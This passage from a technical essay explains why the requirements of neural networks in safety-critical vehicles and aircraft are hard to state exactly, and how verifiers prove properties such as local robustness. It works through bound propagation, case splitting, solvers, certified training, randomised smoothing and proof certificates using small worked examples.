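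Salay and Czarnecki had proposed something similar for cars. Developers would first have to ask whether they need machine learning at all. If they do, they would have to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, or justify a different choice in the safety case. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be specified completely, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can, and engineers could program it conventionally using laser or radar sensors. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, the second requirement is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, but not for one that has to decide which of two obstacles to hit.

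Rudin's case is weakest for raw images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a list of rules about pixels would be as unreadable as the weights. Her group built a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, so it can show which training wing it matched to a wing in the photograph. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks. But it measures similarity with learned features, so this part of the model is still opaque, though less is hidden than in an ordinary network. Other researchers later showed that image compression or slight noise could make the network match patches that look nothing alike to a person.

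Valentin suggests a compromise for the runway camera. Engineers would train the network so that separate internal values correspond to the sideways offset and the heading, then test that each value responds to its own quantity and ignores things like the time of day. A simple formula would calculate the final answer from these values. A reviewer could then read the formula and compare each value with a measured position. A trained network would still turn the pixels into those values, and the reviewer could test that network but not interpret it.

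## What it would mean to prove that a network meets its requirements

Premise 4 is that nobody can state a network's requirements exactly and prove that it meets them. The first question is whether the requirements can be stated exactly, because a proof needs an exact claim.

### The form of a provable claim

A network is a function *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *f(x)*. A provable claim about it has the form

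for every *x* in *X*, *f(x)* satisfies *P*

where *X* is a set of inputs and *P* is a condition on the output, which may also refer to *x*. The notation varies, but Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) both pair a condition on inputs with a condition on outputs in this way. A program called a verifier then tries to find a counterexample, meaning an input in *X* whose output breaks *P*, or to show that there is none. A passed test covers one input, while a proof covers all of *X*, including inputs that nobody has tried.

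Some tasks fit this form easily. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the examples of a network that outputs the largest of several numbers and one that sorts them. An engineer could specify the small stripe detector just as exactly. Let *X* be all pictures whose third and fourth columns are at least 4 units darker than the other three, and let *P* be an output below 0.5, since a dark stripe is not a bright one. The claim that every picture in *X* gives an output satisfying *P* is false, because the row 8 8 2 2 8 belongs to *X* and gives an output of 0.98.

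Suppose that a camera network has to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres. If the network outputs a list of boxes drawn on the image, *P* might require a box around each pedestrian, but checking this requires knowing where the pedestrians are. *X* should be the set of all images containing a pedestrian within 50 metres. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) tries to write down a requirement of this kind and gets no further than ∀*x* ∈ ?, Φ?(*f(x)*), where ∀ means "for every" and Φ is the paper's letter for *P*.

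*X* is hard to define because any grid of pixel values counts as an image. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, a number with about 7,400 digits, and nearly all of them look like noise. Nobody can list the ones that show pedestrians. A rule that identified them without error would do instead, but it would already be a perfect pedestrian detector, which would make the network unnecessary.

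Strictly speaking, no such rule can exist for a single image, because whether an image belongs to *X* depends on the scene in front of the camera, and different scenes can produce the same pixels. A life-size photograph of a man on the side of a bus can look just like a man, and a child nearby can fill as many pixels as an adult farther away.

### Legs, torsos and other undefined terms

Defining a pedestrian by body parts excludes many pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki try the definition of an object that has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, in a standing posture. Anything that fits is very likely a pedestrian, but the definition leaves out someone in a wheelchair, someone with one arm, or someone whose head is behind a signpost.

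The definition has a deeper problem, which Salay and Czarnecki call grounding. They write the definition in formal logic and it looks exact, but it replaces one term that is undefined over pixels with four that are also undefined, including Leg(*l*) and Torso(*t*). Nobody can check it against an image until someone defines a leg in terms of pixels, and a leg may be in trousers, under a long coat or half hidden by a pushchair.

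Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), members of a working group of engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other companies, describe the same difficulty in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. The dictionary they use defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out wheelchair users. Requiring the system to detect any "person" fixes that, but the dictionary defines "person" using "human", which needs its own definition, and so on without end. They note that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It matters most when the concept in the requirement, such as a human being, is very different from the data the system receives, such as an image.

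One way to narrow the gap is to write the definition in a language closer to pictures. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a jointed wire-frame of the body that a program can fit to an image. People can inspect the frame and judge which postures it allows. But the best-known method of this kind, the Deformable Part Model, learns partly from example images, so the definition still depends on data.

The operational design domain (ODD) has a similar gap. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, argue that no description of operating conditions can be complete, because anything physically possible can happen. Designers of a motorway system may leave out cyclists because the law bans them there, but a cyclist may still turn up. Engineers still have to set a boundary so that they have something to design and test against.

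Since nobody can fill in *X* and *P* as intended, researchers prove other claims and argue that these are close enough. The table shows what the main substitute claims use for *X* and *P*.

| Substitute | Inputs covered (*X*) | Condition on the output (*P*) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | The images in a data set | The answer equals the label |
| Local robustness | All images very close to a sample image | The answer is the same as for the sample |
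| Partial rule | All inputs that meet an exact condition | The output avoids one stated mistake |
| Simulator | All images the simulator can draw | The answer matches the simulated scene |
| Whole vehicle | All situations in a model of the world | The vehicle stays out of danger |

### Labelled data as the specification

If *X* is a set of labelled images, the claim is exact, and engineers can check it by running the network once on each image, but it covers only those images. Salay and Czarnecki add that training fits the network to its data, so agreement with the training set is nearly automatic and is poor evidence. Dangerous situations are also often rare, so the data may contain few of them. Using a separate test set deals with the first problem, but a test set is still only a sample.

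Delseny and colleagues nevertheless count the data as part of the specification, because sometimes only the data define the intended function. They conclude that the data must meet the standards for written requirements, such as being correct, complete and consistent, and must also represent the real environment. But they concede that nobody can show that a sample is representative without knowing the true distribution of situations. Marko and colleagues call training data an implicit specification, and doubt that anyone can express it in a formal language.

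Engineers at the German Aerospace Center have used data to define operating conditions instead of images. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded set of conditions, such as a particular altitude and speed, as a point. Around each point they place a bell-shaped function α*ᵢ*, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these functions as

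α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × …

and count new conditions *x* as inside the ODD if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. For example, if two recorded points give 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest give nothing, α is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If conditions known to be outside the ODD score too high, the method narrows the nearby bells until they do not.

The result is an exact set that anyone can recompute from the same data. This approach works because altitude and speed are measurements with names and units. However, defining the altitudes a runway detector must handle does not define what a runway looks like from those altitudes.

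### Local robustness around sample images

The most common substitute is based on the idea that tiny changes to an image should not change the network's answer, though they often do. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) took photographs of cars that a highly accurate network had classified correctly and searched for small alterations that would change its classification. They found altered photographs that still look like cars to a person, but the network classified them as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane or a horse. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

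Local robustness is the property that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given image *x*₀. As a formula,

for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε, the class of *f(x)* equals the class of *f(x*₀*)*

where ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ is a measure of distance, often the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the limit on it. The formula does not mention cars or pedestrians, so it avoids the grounding problem.

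In the stripe detector, let *x*₀ be the picture with rows 2 2 8 8 2, which scores 1.0. The detector reports a stripe whenever the score is above zero. If every pixel may change by up to 1 unit, then in the worst case the two dark columns on the left get brighter, the stripe gets darker, and the score falls to 0.1. The detector is therefore locally robust at this picture for ε = 1. It is not locally robust for ε = 1.2, because the picture with rows 3.2 3.2 6.8 6.8 2 still shows a bright stripe but scores −0.08.

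Local robustness does not guarantee that the network's answer is correct. In the same example, the detector is also locally robust for ε = 1 at the dark stripe 8 8 2 2 8, where it gives the wrong answer throughout the region. A proof of local robustness shows that the answer is the same throughout the region, but someone still has to know that the answer for *x*₀ is right.

The regions are also small compared with ordinary variation. If the bright stripe moves one column to the right, two of the five pixels in each row change by 6 units, which is far outside ε = 1. Making ε larger does not help. At ε = 3, the region around the bright stripe includes the row 5 5 5 5 5, which has no stripe, so the network would have to give a wrong answer to satisfy the formula. Huang and colleagues have to assume that every image in the region has the same true class, and the user, who picks the region, is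 responsible for making that true.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) likewise reports that nearly all specifications used in research are small regions around reference images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) reports that the regions verifiers could prove were too small to cover new test images. It proposes defining a region by which neurons are on or off, rather than by distance from a reference image. *X* then contains every input that produces the pattern typical of, say, a handwritten 7. On a standard set of handwritten digits, such patterns covered 84% of the data. These regions are much larger, but they are defined by the network's own internal values, so nobody can tell by reading the specification which pictures are in them.

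Another possible requirement is robustness everywhere, meaning that any two images within ε of each other get the same class. Girard-Satabin and colleagues consider this infeasible to verify. If pixel values can vary continuously, no useful classifier could satisfy it. If someone gradually turns a picture of a car into a picture of a horse, the classifier's answer has to change somewhere, and the two pictures on either side of that point break the rule. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a weaker version that lets the answer change where the network's confidence is low.

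### Partial rules

A requirement such as "never steer towards an occupied lane" can be exact even though it covers only part of what a driving network should do. Cheng and colleagues proved a rule of this kind for their highway network, with *X* as the set of all traffic descriptions with a vehicle on the left. Aircraft collision avoidance allows a much fuller specification, again because its inputs are measured quantities such as distance and speed.

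Such a proof does not show that the traffic description is accurate. If the camera system that produces it misses a motorcycle, the highway network can steer into the motorcycle without breaking the rule. If the network's input were the camera image itself, someone would have to define "occupied" over pixels, which is as hard as defining "pedestrian". Marko and colleagues similarly say that designers can usually state mathematically what they want from a control component, but not from a perception component. They would like perception to detect everything that affects the vehicle's decisions and nothing else, but they do not know how to write that formally.

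Rules can also be so weak that a useless network satisfies them. A network that never suggests a manoeuvre satisfies a rule against steering towards an occupied lane, and a detector that reports nothing satisfies a rule against reporting a pedestrian nine feet tall. Salay and Czarnecki ask developers to find the strongest partial specification they can, and to write requirements for the data that cover what it leaves out.

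One useful type of rule, an invariant, compares two of the network's answers. If *g* is a change that should make no difference, such as moving the picture one pixel to the right or adding snow, the rule is *f(g(x))* = *f(x)* for every *x*. This rule can be stated without knowing whether *x* contains a pedestrian. But a detector that gives the same answer for every image satisfies every invariant, so such rules can only support other evidence. For snow, someone also has to supply *g* as a program that draws snow, and the proof covers only snow drawn by that program.

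### Simulators that define the images

Girard-Satabin and colleagues take this idea much further by letting a program draw the whole scene. A driving simulator starts from a list of settings *s*, which includes the number of pedestrians, their positions, the weather and the road. It turns them into an image *g(s)*. *X* is now the set of all images the simulator can produce, and the right answer for each image is in its settings. If *p* is the perception network, the requirement is

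for every *s* in *S*, ‖*s* − *p(g(s))*‖ ≤ δ

where *S* is the set of all allowed settings and δ is the largest acceptable error. The network has to recover the scene from the image. In practice, it only needs to recover the settings that matter, such as where the pedestrians are.

Engineers could now state the original requirement exactly. For every *s* with a pedestrian within 50 metres, the network must report a pedestrian no more than, say, one metre from the position in *s*. They would still have to exclude a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry, because no network could distinguish that scene from an empty pavement if both produce the same image. A simulator can count each pedestrian's visible pixels, so engineers can define this exclusion exactly too.

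The framework separates perception from the reasoning that chooses a driving action. Engineers would prove the perception network correct once, then prove the much simpler reasoning component correct for each country's traffic rules. Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried neither step on a realistic system. Proving anything about *g(s)* requires expressing the simulator as a formula, which they left for later. Their toy example used small black-and-white pictures in which each white pixel was an obstacle, and the network had to call for a change of direction if any were in the lower half. This requirement can be specified exactly without a simulator because the obstacles are defined directly as pixels.

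A proof like this matters on the road only if the simulated images look realistic and cover the situations a car will meet. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which the camera of a partly automated car failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. They think a human test designer would be unlikely to think of that combination. A proof over all simulator settings would include it anyway, provided the simulator can draw a white truck against a bright sky and the two blend together in the simulated image as they did in the real camera.

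Researchers have since replaced hand-built simulators with generative models, networks trained to produce images. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow, 2019) uses one to define robustness over a very large set of realistic examples instead of a finite sample. A generative model is itself a network, so a verifier can analyse it together with the network under test.

The most advanced result of this kind is by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. In their test case, a car approaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image, and another sets how hard the car brakes. The researchers trained a small generative model to generate the camera image from the car's distance and speed, plus a few physical quantities such as lighting. They divided the possible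 starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they tried to prove that the car stops short of the obstacle from every start in the cell, whatever images the model generates along the way. They also analysed a greyscale version of the task with an older generative model made by other researchers.

| Generative model | Similarity to images it was not trained on (1 = identical) | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided |
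|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, greyscale | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New, colour | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

They had so far analysed almost none of the undecided cells. Some collisions are probably unavoidable, since a car that starts too close and too fast cannot stop in time, whatever its networks do.

The greyscale result is complete, but it applies to the model that produces worse images. Akinwande and colleagues found that the older models got the average brightness of a scene about right but lost its structure. A proof over such images is just as valid mathematically, but we learn less from it about a real car. Even the better model was trained on images from a driving simulator rather than a real camera, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera it replaces.

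### Requirements on the whole vehicle

Formal verification requires a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) question whether anyone needs to specify the perception network. They suggest proving a property of the whole vehicle instead, such as that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving. This requirement is about positions in the world, which have units, and it applies whether or not the object is a pedestrian.

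This property is a little less straightforward to specify than they say, because a car cannot guarantee its distance from a cyclist who swerves into it. The requirement therefore needs assumptions about how others behave. Seshia and colleagues look for assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee the property and that the car can check as it drives. They admit that in rush-hour traffic, engineers may not be able to list everything in the environment that matters. A very cautious model that allows any behaviour does not solve this, because the verifier then reports many failures that could never happen.

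Engineers also have to translate a requirement on the vehicle into one on the network, such as a limit on its error. Suppose a car must stop before it reaches an obstacle. It travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It covers 10 metres before braking and 25 while braking, so it needs 35 metres to stop. If it reacts as soon as the network reports an obstacle at 45 metres, it stops in time as long as the network overestimates the distance by no more than 10 metres.

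*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes such a limit as a perception contract. For each true state of the vehicle, the contract gives a set of readings that must always include the real one. Engineers can then prove that the vehicle is safe with any perception system that satisfies the contract. They still have to show that this network satisfies it for every image the camera might take, so *X* is again a set of images that nobody can define. Researchers have built contracts for lane keeping and aircraft landing from recorded data, which supports the limit for conditions like the recorded ones.

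Contracts make the problem smaller. "Never report an obstacle more than 10 metres too far away" is easier to test and argue about than "detect pedestrians", because testers can tell whether a test drive broke the contract without deciding what counts as a pedestrian.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a similar structure for AI systems in general. Each system would come with a quantitative guarantee, produced from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's environment behaves, and the safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not. The world model can be incomplete, but it must include every effect of the system that matters to the specification,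 and where possible it should overestimate the dangers.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker objects that this approach has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. The speaker would prefer researchers to spend that effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that engineers have known about such practical limits for decades, and that strong guarantees against major threats from AI are unlikely in the near term.

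In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of formal verification replied that AI systems will become much better at mathematics, and that people should design systems whose safety can be formally verified. Better mathematics would help with verification, but it does not answer the objection about the world model, because no proof can establish that a simulated pedestrian looks like a real one.

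The point about design is stronger. Moving a problem is worthwhile if that makes it easier, and designers have some control over whether it does. Engineers can measure how a car brakes on wet roads and put a cautious figure in the model. If the car measures distance by laser, the model needs to include only the laser's errors, which engineers can also measure. But if the car relies on a camera, the model has to include the appearance of everything the camera might see, and the critics' objection applies in full.

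### Vague requirements in ordinary software

Verification proves that a network satisfies a formula. A verifier cannot do validation, which means showing that the formula expresses what people want. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the task of proving a program safe into three proofs: that the network satisfies a formula about vectors of numbers, that the formula implies a claim about real quantities, and that this claim implies the whole program behaves properly. The second step can go wrong in simple ways. For example, if a yes-or-no input is coded as 0 or 1, verifiers often allow every number in between to save computing time, so they have to consider meaningless inputs such as 0.97. Even with all three proofs, safety still depends on someone having chosen the right requirement for the program.

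The requirements for ordinary software also start out vague, and Seshia and colleagues note that good formal specifications are hard to write even where formal verification has been most successful. Authorities have still approved the software in today's aircraft, so vague initial requirements are not enough to prevent sign-off.

For the ground warning, engineers set an exact limit of 500 feet before anyone wrote code. Pilots can argue that 500 feet is too low, and a reviewer can check that the code uses 500. But for the pedestrian detector, nobody writes an exact requirement that experts could dispute or that a reviewer could check the network against.

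But the lack of exact requirements has more to do with the task than with neural networks. The highway network could have an exact rule because its inputs were meaningful quantities. A programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would start from the same vague requirement as a network's developers and would have to invent exact rules about edges and shapes. Reviewers could trace every line of code to those rules, but the rules would still be wrong for many pedestrians. The program could pass every check of its code against its requirements and still miss more people than a network with no exact requirements.

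## How a property of a network is proved

A verifier takes an exactly stated property of a network and reports that it is true, false or unknown. Nobody has to understand what the neurons represent. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. A program that tried a million random inputs and reported a proof when it found no counterexample would always give an answer, but it would not be sound, because it could have missed one. A program that always reported "unknown" would be sound but useless. Certification depends on soundness above all, and DO-178C requires it of any formal analysis that replaces testing.

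### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show how the main methods work. Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ can each be any number from −1 to 1.

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The claim is that *y* ≤ 2.5 for every allowed input. Testing the four corners of the input square gives outputs of 2, 2, 0 and 0, which fits the claim, but the square contains infinitely many other points. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) builds a larger worked example on the same two neurons.

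### Bounding the output

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between −2 and 2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of *h*₂, so *y* lies between 0 and 4. These bounds are correct, but they don't prove that *y* ≤ 2.5. The calculation treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as unrelated, but they cannot both be 2, because *x*₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

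The problem also arises without ReLU. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) add the same two sums directly. The total is 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4. Such errors can grow quickly from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals instead of tighter bounds for some intermediate values, the final bounds moved by less than 6 in a four-layer network that classifies handwritten digits, but by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

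Linear relaxation does better because it expresses each bound in terms of the inputs. If *z* is between −2 and 2, the straight line *z*/2 + 1 is never below ReLU(*z*). The two meet at *z* = −2 and *z* = 2, and the line is higher everywhere in between. Using the line for both neurons gives

*y* ≤ ((*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1) + ((*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1) = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Here *x*₂ cancels out, so the bound improves from 4 to 3. The claim is still unproved, because the line fits ReLU poorly near its bend. At *z* = 0 the line gives 1, but ReLU gives 0.

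Both methods are forms of bound propagation, which carries bounds through the network layer by layer. To find the smallest possible output, a verifier also needs a line below each ReLU, and any line α*z* with α between 0 and 1 works. In the example, α = 0 gives *y* ≥ 0, which is exact, while α = 1 gives only *y* ≥ 2*x*₁ ≥ −2. The CROWN method sets these slopes by a rule, and α-CROWN adjusts them step by step to tighten the result, much as training adjusts weights. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on 30 properties of a digit-reading network. Intervals proved none of them, CROWN proved 6 and α-CROWN proved 13.

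The same methods work on convolutional networks, since a convolution is only multiplication and addition. For the stripe detector, interval arithmetic alone proves local robustness at the picture with rows 2 2 8 8 2 for changes of up to 1 unit, and it gives the exact worst-case score of 0.1. The score is exact because no ReLU switches on or off within the region and the two active neurons depend on different pixels.

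Limiting how fast the output can change also bounds it. In the two-neuron network, each layer's multipliers can stretch the distance between two points by a factor of at most √2, and ReLU never stretches it. Two inputs a distance *d* apart therefore give outputs that differ by at most √2 × √2 × *d* = 2*d*. The output at the centre of the square is 0, and no allowed input is farther than √2 from the centre, so *y* ≤ 2√2, or about 2.83. This also falls short of a proof, but it takes little computation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that such a check takes milliseconds per image.

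### Splitting into cases

A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. Once we assume a state for each neuron, *y* is a linear formula.

| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | Formula for *y* | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero or more | zero or more | 2*x*₁ | 2 |
| zero or more | negative | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 |
| negative | zero or more | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

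Every allowed input belongs to one of the four cases, so *y* never exceeds 2, which proves the claim. If the claim had been *y* ≤ 1.5, the same analysis would have produced a counterexample, such as *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. Splitting into cases is therefore both sound and complete.

The drawback is that the number of cases can grow exponentially. A ReLU is undecided if some allowed inputs make it active and others make it inactive, and *n* undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. The same growth makes it impractical to follow every path through a large network. The problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that no known method always avoids this kind of growth. But only undecided ReLUs add cases, and none of the stripe detector's three ReLUs was undecided in the region above, so there was only one case.

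### Using a constraint solver

Engineers can also give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. They write the network as a list of constraints, add the opposite of the claim, here *y* > 2.5, and have the solver look for values that satisfy everything. Any such values are a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exist, the claim is true.

The difficulty is that ReLU is not linear. Mixed-integer programming (MIP) deals with this by adding a switch δ for each undecided ReLU, which must be either 0 or 1. For a neuron whose input *z* lies between −2 and 2, the constraints are

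*h* ≥ 0,  *h* ≥ *z*,  *h* ≤ 2δ,  *h* ≤ *z* + 2(1 − δ).

The third constraint forces *h* to be 0 when δ = 0, and the fourth forces *h* to equal *z* when δ = 1. Everything else is linear, so the solver can use standard methods and search over the switches. If δ could be a fraction, the largest possible *h* would be *z*/2 + 1, which is the line from the linear relaxation. The constraints need limits on *z* that are known in advance (here −2 and 2), and tighter limits make the search faster. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a verifier that first gets rough limits from interval arithmetic, then computes tighter ones only where they would help.

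Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines a solver for arithmetic with logical reasoning about either-or choices. Reluplex is an early SMT solver for networks, and its developers tested it on aircraft collision avoidance. It starts by allowing a ReLU's output to differ from the value its input requires. In the example, it might start with *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 and *h*₁ = *h*₂ = 1.5, so that *y* = 3. These values satisfy the linear constraints, but both sums are 1, so each neuron should output 1. The solver adjusts the values to repair one ReLU at a time. If it has to repair the same one too often, it splits the problem into a case where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. It may therefore finish without splitting every ReLU.

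### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the speed of bounding with the completeness of splitting. The verifier first computes a quick bound for the whole problem. If that bound settles the claim, the verifier stops. Otherwise, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part separately.

In the example, linear relaxation gives *y* ≤ 3, so the verifier splits on the first neuron. If this neuron is inactive, *y* = *h*₂ ≤ 2, and the verifier can finish that case without considering whether the second neuron is active. If the first neuron is active,

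*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ((*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1) = 1.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 1 ≤ 3,

which is still too high. The verifier then splits on the second neuron and gets *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ or *y* = 2*x*₁, both at most 2. It has used three cases instead of four. The saving is much larger in a big network, where settling a case with 50 ReLUs still undecided could avoid up to 2⁵⁰ further cases.

The verifier can also split the inputs. For *x*₁ ≤ 0.5, the earlier bound *x*₁ + 2 is at most 2.5. For *x*₁ ≥ 0.5, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, so the closer line 0.8*z* + 0.4 bounds each ReLU from above and gives *y* ≤ 1.6*x*₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4. Two cases are now enough. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as distances and speeds. A camera image has thousands of inputs, so verifiers for image networks usually split ReLUs.

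*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best-performing verifiers combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound. They run on graphics processors, which can bound thousands of cases at once.

When a claim is false, it may be useful to know for what share of the inputs it fails. The claim *y* ≤ 1.5 fails on about 14% of the input square. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe methods that work backwards from a set of outputs to the inputs that produce them, and can prove that a property holds on at least a stated share of the inputs. If some inputs are more likely than others, as they usually are in traffic or weather, this share may differ from the probability that the property holds.

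### Training a network to be easier to prove

Another approach, certified training, changes the network. It computes bounds on the output over a small region around each training image, then adjusts the weights to lower the penalty for the worst answer the bounds allow, not just for the answer on the image. The bounds are often intervals, because these take little computation and the training algorithm can easily work out how each weight affects them.

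Suppose the two-neuron network multiplies *x*₂ by an adjustable weight *w* between 0 and 1, so that *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *wx*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *wx*₂). The original network has *w* = 1. The true maximum of *y* is 2 for every *w*, but interval arithmetic gives *y* ≤ 2(1 + *w*). Training that penalises a high bound will therefore reduce *w*. Once *w* reaches 0.25, the bound is 2.5 and interval arithmetic proves the claim immediately.

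However, the network's output for *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1 has also fallen, from 1 to 0.25. If *x*₂ carried useful information, the network now uses less of it, which is one way certified training can reduce accuracy. Newer methods are designed to limit this reduction. One of them, MTL-IBP, balances the interval penalty against the penalty on adversarial examples found by a search.

Certified training makes proofs easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a new image, so engineers have to run a verifier afterwards. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, a leading verifier tried to prove local robustness for six image networks trained with MTL-IBP. With 1,000 seconds for each image, it left about 5% of the cases unsettled.

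### Randomised smoothing

The methods described so far all analyse the network's weights, which takes a lot of computation when the network is large. Randomised smoothing only needs to run the network. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard version in 2019. It turns a classifier *f* into a new classifier *g*. To classify an image, *g* makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs *f* on all of them and returns the most common answer.

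A small change to the original image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of copies that get each answer can't change much. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and *f* gives the leading answer with probability *p*, which is more than one half. Then *g* gives the same answer for every image within a distance

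*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Distance here is the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes.

For example, suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25, and *f* labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of an image "pedestrian". Nobody can calculate *p* exactly, because that would mean averaging over every possible pattern of noise, but we can infer from the sample with 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, *R* is about 0.25 × 2.29, or 0.57.

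The guarantee is probabilistic because *p* is an estimate. There is up to a one-in-a-thousand chance that an unlucky sample has made *R* too large. Huang, Kroening and colleagues call this kind of result a statistical guarantee in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Lowering the chance of error to one in a billion would shrink *R* by less than 2%.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee applies to *g* and not to *f*, which may still have adversarial examples nearby. A car would have to run *g*, processing many noisy copies of every camera frame, and *f* has to be good at recognising noisy images. The distance is also small for a whole image. A change of 0.57 spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture alters each value by less than half of one of the usual 256 brightness steps.

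### Checking the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in one set of image tests. The organisers later found that these results were unsound because of a problem with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and provides a way to catch such errors. It contains 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at chosen points and to make those points hard for ordinary searches to find. Any verifier that reports a proof for a region containing one of the 206 hidden counterexamples must be wrong. The tests exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 competition.

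Eight of the 13 verifiers in that competition gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, was not among the eight.

A verifier can support its answer with evidence that a simpler program can check. For a false claim, a counterexample is enough, since anyone can run the network on it. For a true claim, the verifier can write a proof certificate, which lists the cases it used and why each one contains no counterexample. The constraints in each case are linear, and Farkas' lemma guarantees that if they contradict each other, some weighted sum of them makes the contradiction obvious. The certificate for the two-neuron network could look like this.

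| Case | *y* is at most | Input limits to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 | ½ × (*x*₁ ≤ 1) and ½ × (−*x*₂ ≤ 1) | *y* ≤ 2 |
| First active, second inactive | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1 × (*x*₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (*x*₂ ≤ 1) | *y* ≤ 2 |
| Both active | 2*x*₁ | 2 × (*x*₁ ≤ 1) | *y* ≤ 2 |

Each result contradicts *y* > 2.5. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right. It doesn't have to find the cases or the multipliers, which is the hard part. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time needed to check such a sum grows in proportion to the size of the constraints.

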